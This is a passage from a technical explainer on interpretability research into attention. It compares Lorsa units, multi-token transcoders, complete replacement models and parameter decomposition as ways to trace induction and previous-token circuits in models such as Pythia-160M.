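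The 96 circuits aren't just copies of Pythia's 12. The layer left 12.4 per cent of the variance in the output unexplained when the researchers froze the query and key weights at their original values, and 11.3 per cent when it learned them from scratch. The gain from learning the weights is small, though. If the frozen version had only the 12 original attention patterns to work with, those patterns were enough for nearly all of what Lorsa can reproduce. *Low-Rank Sparse Attention (Lorsa)*, the documentation from OpenMOSS, the team behind the method, now strongly recommends starting training from the original weights.

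He and colleagues also asked GPT-4o to explain Lorsa units and attention-output SAE features and then to predict their behaviour from the explanations. In 24 comparisons across Pythia's layers, Lorsa did better in six, worse in three, and about equally well in the rest. So Lorsa units are about as easy to label as SAE features.

### A unit that copies "you"

The group's most detailed induction example is a unit in layer 5 of Pythia-160M that copies the word "you". It resembles the "board" feature and the hundreds of other single-token induction features that Kissane's group counted, but it also has queries and keys to examine.

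The unit mainly reads features for "current token is you" or "your" through $w_v$, and its output activates a feature that makes "you" more likely as the next token. Its attention depends mostly on "current token is X" on the query side. On the key side, it depends on "previous token is X" and "current token is you". X can be any of several words that often precede "you", such as "with", "thank" or "do". K-composition predicts this match between the query's current token and the key's previous token, but the unit also attends more to keys whose current token is the word being copied.

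To find these features, He et al. deleted one feature at a time from the unit's input, recomputed only the queries or only the keys, and measured how much the attention pattern changed. This is close to the experiment missing from the "WebM" trace. But they removed the features from the replacement layer's keys, so the result shows what Lorsa's attention depends on, not necessarily what Pythia's does.

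The researchers rank each feature by its largest effect anywhere in a million tokens. An average would hide a feature like "previous token is thank", which matters only when "thank" comes up again. But one odd text can put a feature at the top of the list. The researchers also measured the effects only where the unit was active, so this unit's list would show mainly "you" even if the shared keys responded to many other current tokens.

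### Two heads that do the same thing

Pythia's heads 5.0 and 5.7 contribute almost equally to the "you" unit, but this may not be attention superposition, because each is an induction head on its own. To measure how much each head contributes to induction, the group used path patching, which removes a head's output and prevents the change from reaching later attention heads. Head 5.0 had the largest effect by far (4.00), and head 5.7 had the third largest (0.62). If each head can find and copy "you" by itself, the unit only adds up two versions of the same behaviour and doesn't meet Luger and colleagues' standard for attention superposition.

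The same doubt applies to the overall numbers. He et al. say in their main text that about a quarter of Pythia's Lorsa units span several heads, but in an appendix they say about half do, with a quarter of the units spanning two heads, an eighth spanning three, and an eighth spanning more. They count how many heads are needed to account for 90 per cent of a unit's output, so a unit that gets 88 per cent from one head still counts as spanning two. The numbers show that heads overlap in what they write, and this overlap could be redundancy.

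### Units for the preceding token

He's group lists two units in Pythia that mark the preceding token. Unit 4.5167 is labeled "previous token is can/could", and unit 11.6084 is labeled "previous token is make". The labels come from automated interpretation, and the paper reports no test of whether the units stay active when the current token changes.

The "make" unit is in layer 11, the last layer of Pythia-160M, so no induction head can read its output. The unit must help predict the next token directly, for example by making words that often follow "make" more likely, whatever the current token is. Unit 4.5167 comes just before the layer with the strongest induction head and could write a feature that this head reads. However, the researchers say their early attempts to find Lorsa units connected through queries or keys failed.

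Part of the difficulty may come from using path patching to search for units with a particular function, because it ignores influence that passes through later attention heads. A previous-token unit affects induction only through a later head, so this search would miss its role.

They had more success with a two-layer model, in which they replaced the attention layers with Lorsa and the MLP layers with transcoders. They expanded the attention scores into feature pairs, as Ge and colleagues had done for "WebM", and combined this with ordinary attribution and deletions on the query-key side. The result was a graph of an induction circuit made entirely of sparse units. It is the only such circuit they report, and they don't measure how much of the attention score the pairs supply. The transcoder features did little of interest in the circuit, which they attribute to the model's limited abilities.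 The circuit is therefore a weak test for larger models, where the "WebM" trace suggests that MLP layers re-encode the tokens first.

In the ICLR 2026 version, He and colleagues also report "subtoken induction heads", which work with characters instead of tokens. This kind of induction may not need a preceding-token feature. Suppose a surname is a single token at its first mention, and later only its first letter appears as a token. To complete the name, a head should attend to the earlier surname itself, because the matching letter is inside that token. A feature such as "this token starts with M" would be enough for the key, and an MLP layer could compute it without a previous-token head.

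### Multi-token transcoders

Anthropic's interpretability team tried a different replacement in 2025, which keeps the model's own attention patterns. Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues, in *Progress on Attention*, call it a multi-token transcoder and ask readers to treat the results as preliminary. Each feature works in three steps:

1. An encoder computes the feature's activation $f_i(s)$ at every source position, as in an SAE.
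2. A learned mixture of the layer's attention patterns moves these activations to later positions.
3. A decoder writes one direction at each destination, scaled by the amount that arrived.

The amount that arrives at position $q$ is

$$g_i(q) = \sum_s \left( \sum_h \ell_{i,h}\, A_h(q,s) \right) f_i(s)$$

where $A_h$ is the attention pattern of head $h$ in the original model and $\ell_{i,h}$ is how much feature $i$ uses that head. The weights $\ell_{i,h}$ are the same for every text, unlike the head loadings that Kamath's group computed for "Aunt Sally".

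As an invented example, suppose a "river" feature has an activation of 6 at its source. Its weights on two heads are 0.7 and 0.3, and from the later token "lamp" those heads attend to "river" with weights of 0.9 and 0.8. The amount that reaches "lamp" is then 6 × (0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.8), or about 5.2.

Jermyn's group trained transcoders with 100,000 features on an 18-layer model. Some features clearly performed induction, and these relied mainly on heads already known to be induction heads. Often several of these features used nearly identical mixtures of heads, so they copied different things from the same places.

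The closest result for previous tokens is a common type of feature that attends to the current token and negatively to the one before, which is possible because the weights can be negative. Its activation is roughly the value at the current token minus the value at the previous one, so it is most active where something starts. The researchers aren't sure what it is for and suggest it may detect edges in the text. The feature depends on the previous token, but it doesn't carry that token's identity forward the way "after lamp" does.

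The team also trained a version in which each feature could use only one head. It needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same error, and its features more often attended between tokens that seemed unrelated. The team counts this as moderate evidence for attention superposition. But redundant heads would explain some of the increase in active features. If two heads both copy "river", a transcoder limited to one head per feature needs two "river" features where the ordinary one needs one. Redundancy doesn't so easily explain why the features were also harder to interpret.

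To look for behaviours that span layers, the researchers also trained one SAE on the combined value vectors of layers 4 and 10, which had the clearest induction heads. It needed roughly half as many active features as separate SAEs for the two layers, at the same error. They take this as significant evidence for cross-layer representations. But value vectors contain what a head *could* copy from a position, before any attention is applied. If layers 4 and 10 can both read "river" there, one shared feature will replace two, even if their heads never attend to that position at the same time.

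Jermyn and Luger worked on both *Progress on Attention* and the later HeadVis. *Progress on Attention* claims significant evidence for attention superposition, while HeadVis has no confirmed example. These statements are compatible because the transcoder comparison is a statistic over many features and doesn't identify a specific behaviour that several heads produce only together.

### Complete replacement models

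Transcoder Circuits Thread's *Circuit Tracing* replaces a model's MLP layers with cross-layer transcoders and leaves the attention layers in place. OpenMOSS combined transcoders with Lorsa to replace both with sparse units. In April 2026, Lin, Chanin and Hanna announced in *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* that Neuronpedia could draw graphs for such a "complete replacement model" of Qwen3-1.7B. Neuronpedia's Lorsa layers for this model have about 16,000 units each, 64 of them active at a time.

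In these graphs, attention units are nodes like any other. Selecting one shows the features that contributed most to its attention score, both individually and in query-key pairs. A user could enter the "Aunt Sally" text, find the unit that copies "Sally", and check whether "last token was Aunt" is among its key features. The user should then be able to trace that feature back through the graph to whatever wrote it. Neither the announcement nor Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* reports an induction circuit, so the two-layer graph from He's group is still the only one that shows an induction circuit in this kind of model.

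A complete graph can also explain attention patterns that the original model doesn't have. The "WebM" graph could not, because Ge and colleagues took the attention patterns from GPT-2 Small. A Lorsa layer computes its own patterns and is trained only to produce the right output. If "Sally" appears three times, a unit could attend to a different mention than the original heads do and still copy the right name. The explanation of its attention would then be correct for the replacement layer but not for the original model.

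### Many units for one copying operation

Luger and colleagues object that attention-output SAEs, multi-token transcoders and Lorsa all give each unit a single output direction. A head that copies any word writes in many directions, so these methods split it into many units, such as "copy you" and "copy river", although it may be better to think of copying as one behaviour.

In the multi-token transcoders, induction features with nearly the same mixture of heads share an attention pattern, so a cluster of them could be one copying operation split into pieces. Jermyn's group expected many small clusters for simple rules and a few large ones for copying, but they found a smooth range of cluster sizes. Some induction features may therefore copy a large part of the residual stream and others only a little. If so, neither one unit per word nor one unit for all of induction would describe the model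 well.

An earlier design by the same team could in theory have kept copying together. They trained a wide attention layer with a penalty of the form

$$\left( \lVert W_{QK} \rVert_* \, \lVert W_{OV} \rVert_* \right)^{\beta}, \qquad \tfrac{1}{2} < \beta < 1$$

for each head. Here $W_{QK}$ and $W_{OV}$ are its query-key and output-value circuits, and $\lVert \cdot \rVert_*$ is the nuclear norm, the sum of a matrix's singular values. If every singular value is 1, the norm is simply the number of dimensions the circuit uses. With $\beta = 0.75$, the penalties are:

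| Behaviour | One head | 64 heads |
|---|---|---|
| 64-dimensional match, copying 64 dimensions | $(64 \times 64)^{0.75} = 512$ | $64 \times (64 \times 1)^{0.75} \approx 1{,}448$ |
| 64 unrelated rules, one dimension each | $(64 \times 64)^{0.75} = 512$ | $64 \times (1 \times 1)^{0.75} = 64$ |

Splitting an induction head is inefficient because each piece must repeat the whole match, whereas unrelated rules are more efficient to represent separately. In practice, the replacement layer learned some heads that seemed to perform induction, but the results were always messy. The team suspected poor training rather than a flaw in the idea, and moved on to simpler methods.

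*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey, 2026), published the day after HeadVis, takes a different approach. It divides the model's own weight matrices into simple pieces that must add up to the original. For each text, training picks out the few pieces that matter and checks that the output stays nearly the same when the others are removed in any combination, including combinations chosen to do as much damage as possible. In a four-layer model with 67 million parameters, Braun and colleagues report less feature splitting than with transcoders, and specialised pieces of attention layers that span several heads. Such a piece might be the example Luger's group is looking for, if its function isn't clear from any single head. The paper also cites earlier work of this type that recovered induction heads from a toy model.

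Their pieces are also one-dimensional, so a copying operation would still consist of many pieces. They developed a way to cluster pieces into larger components but rarely used it, because the pieces were usually interpretable without clustering.

### The keys of the new units

Second, Luger and colleagues object that the query-key side stays as complicated as before. Multi-token transcoders take the attention patterns from the model, so they cannot explain those patterns. Lorsa units have their own queries and keys, but with as many dimensions as an ordinary head's.

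One dimension would be too few for induction. In a one-dimensional head, each query and each key is a single number, and the score is their product. Suppose the mark "after lamp" gives a key of 2 and "after stone" gives a key of 3. Any positive query will then produce a higher score for "after stone", even if it is the query for "lamp", and any negative query will produce a higher score for "after lamp". Such a head can pick out the highest or lowest key, but it can't match thousands of tokens each with its own mark. He et al. similarly suggest that an induction unit may need many dimensions because it has to attend to many "previous token is X" features.

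Jermyn's group tried to split the query-key match itself into parts with a method they call QK diagonalization. The method trains one set of features for queries and another for keys, and lets each query feature interact with only one key feature. The attention score is the sum over these fixed pairs, so "current token is lamp" and "after lamp" could form one pair. Almost every variant they tried relied almost entirely on about 1,000 induction pairs, and adding more features did not help. Some pairs matched broader categories than single tokens, such as surnames, words for directions, or syllables in words that start with C or K.

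The thousand readable pairs did not reproduce the induction head's attention well enough to be a good description of it. The researchers could not reduce the normalised error in the attention pattern to about 0.25 without using too many features at once. They came to suspect that no reasonable number of one-dimensional pairs would be enough, and turned to pairs with several dimensions.

The number of dimensions a sparse unit needs will affect how easily it can be interpreted. Luger and colleagues hope that most behaviours need only two to six, a range in which other researchers have interpreted features, but they think some may need nearly all of a head's dimensions. The object-identity match that Lee and colleagues measured already falls outside the two-to-six range.

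### What replacement adds to the four links

An ordinary feature dictionary is enough to show that a preceding-token feature is active after the first [A]. The replacement layers are more useful for the links that involve a head:

| Link | Lorsa | Multi-token transcoders |
|---|---|---|
| A previous-token head writes the mark | one unit holds both the direction read from [A] and the mark written after it | the same, with a fixed list of the original heads involved |
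| The induction head's key reads the mark | a unit has one attention pattern to explain, even if it spans several heads | not covered |
| The head copies [B] | one unit reads [B] and promotes it | the same, with a fixed list of the original heads involved |

With an attention-output SAE, researchers have to trace a feature's sources anew for each text, and if two heads supplied the feature, they have two attention patterns to explain. A complete replacement model could show all four links and the MLP steps between them in one graph.

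The replacement layers can't show that the original model uses the same mark. One could test this in Pythia-160M by taking the direction that unit 4.5167 writes after "can" and subtracting it from the keys of head 5.0. If the original head relies on that mark, it should stop attending to the words that followed "can" but still attend to the words that followed other tokens.
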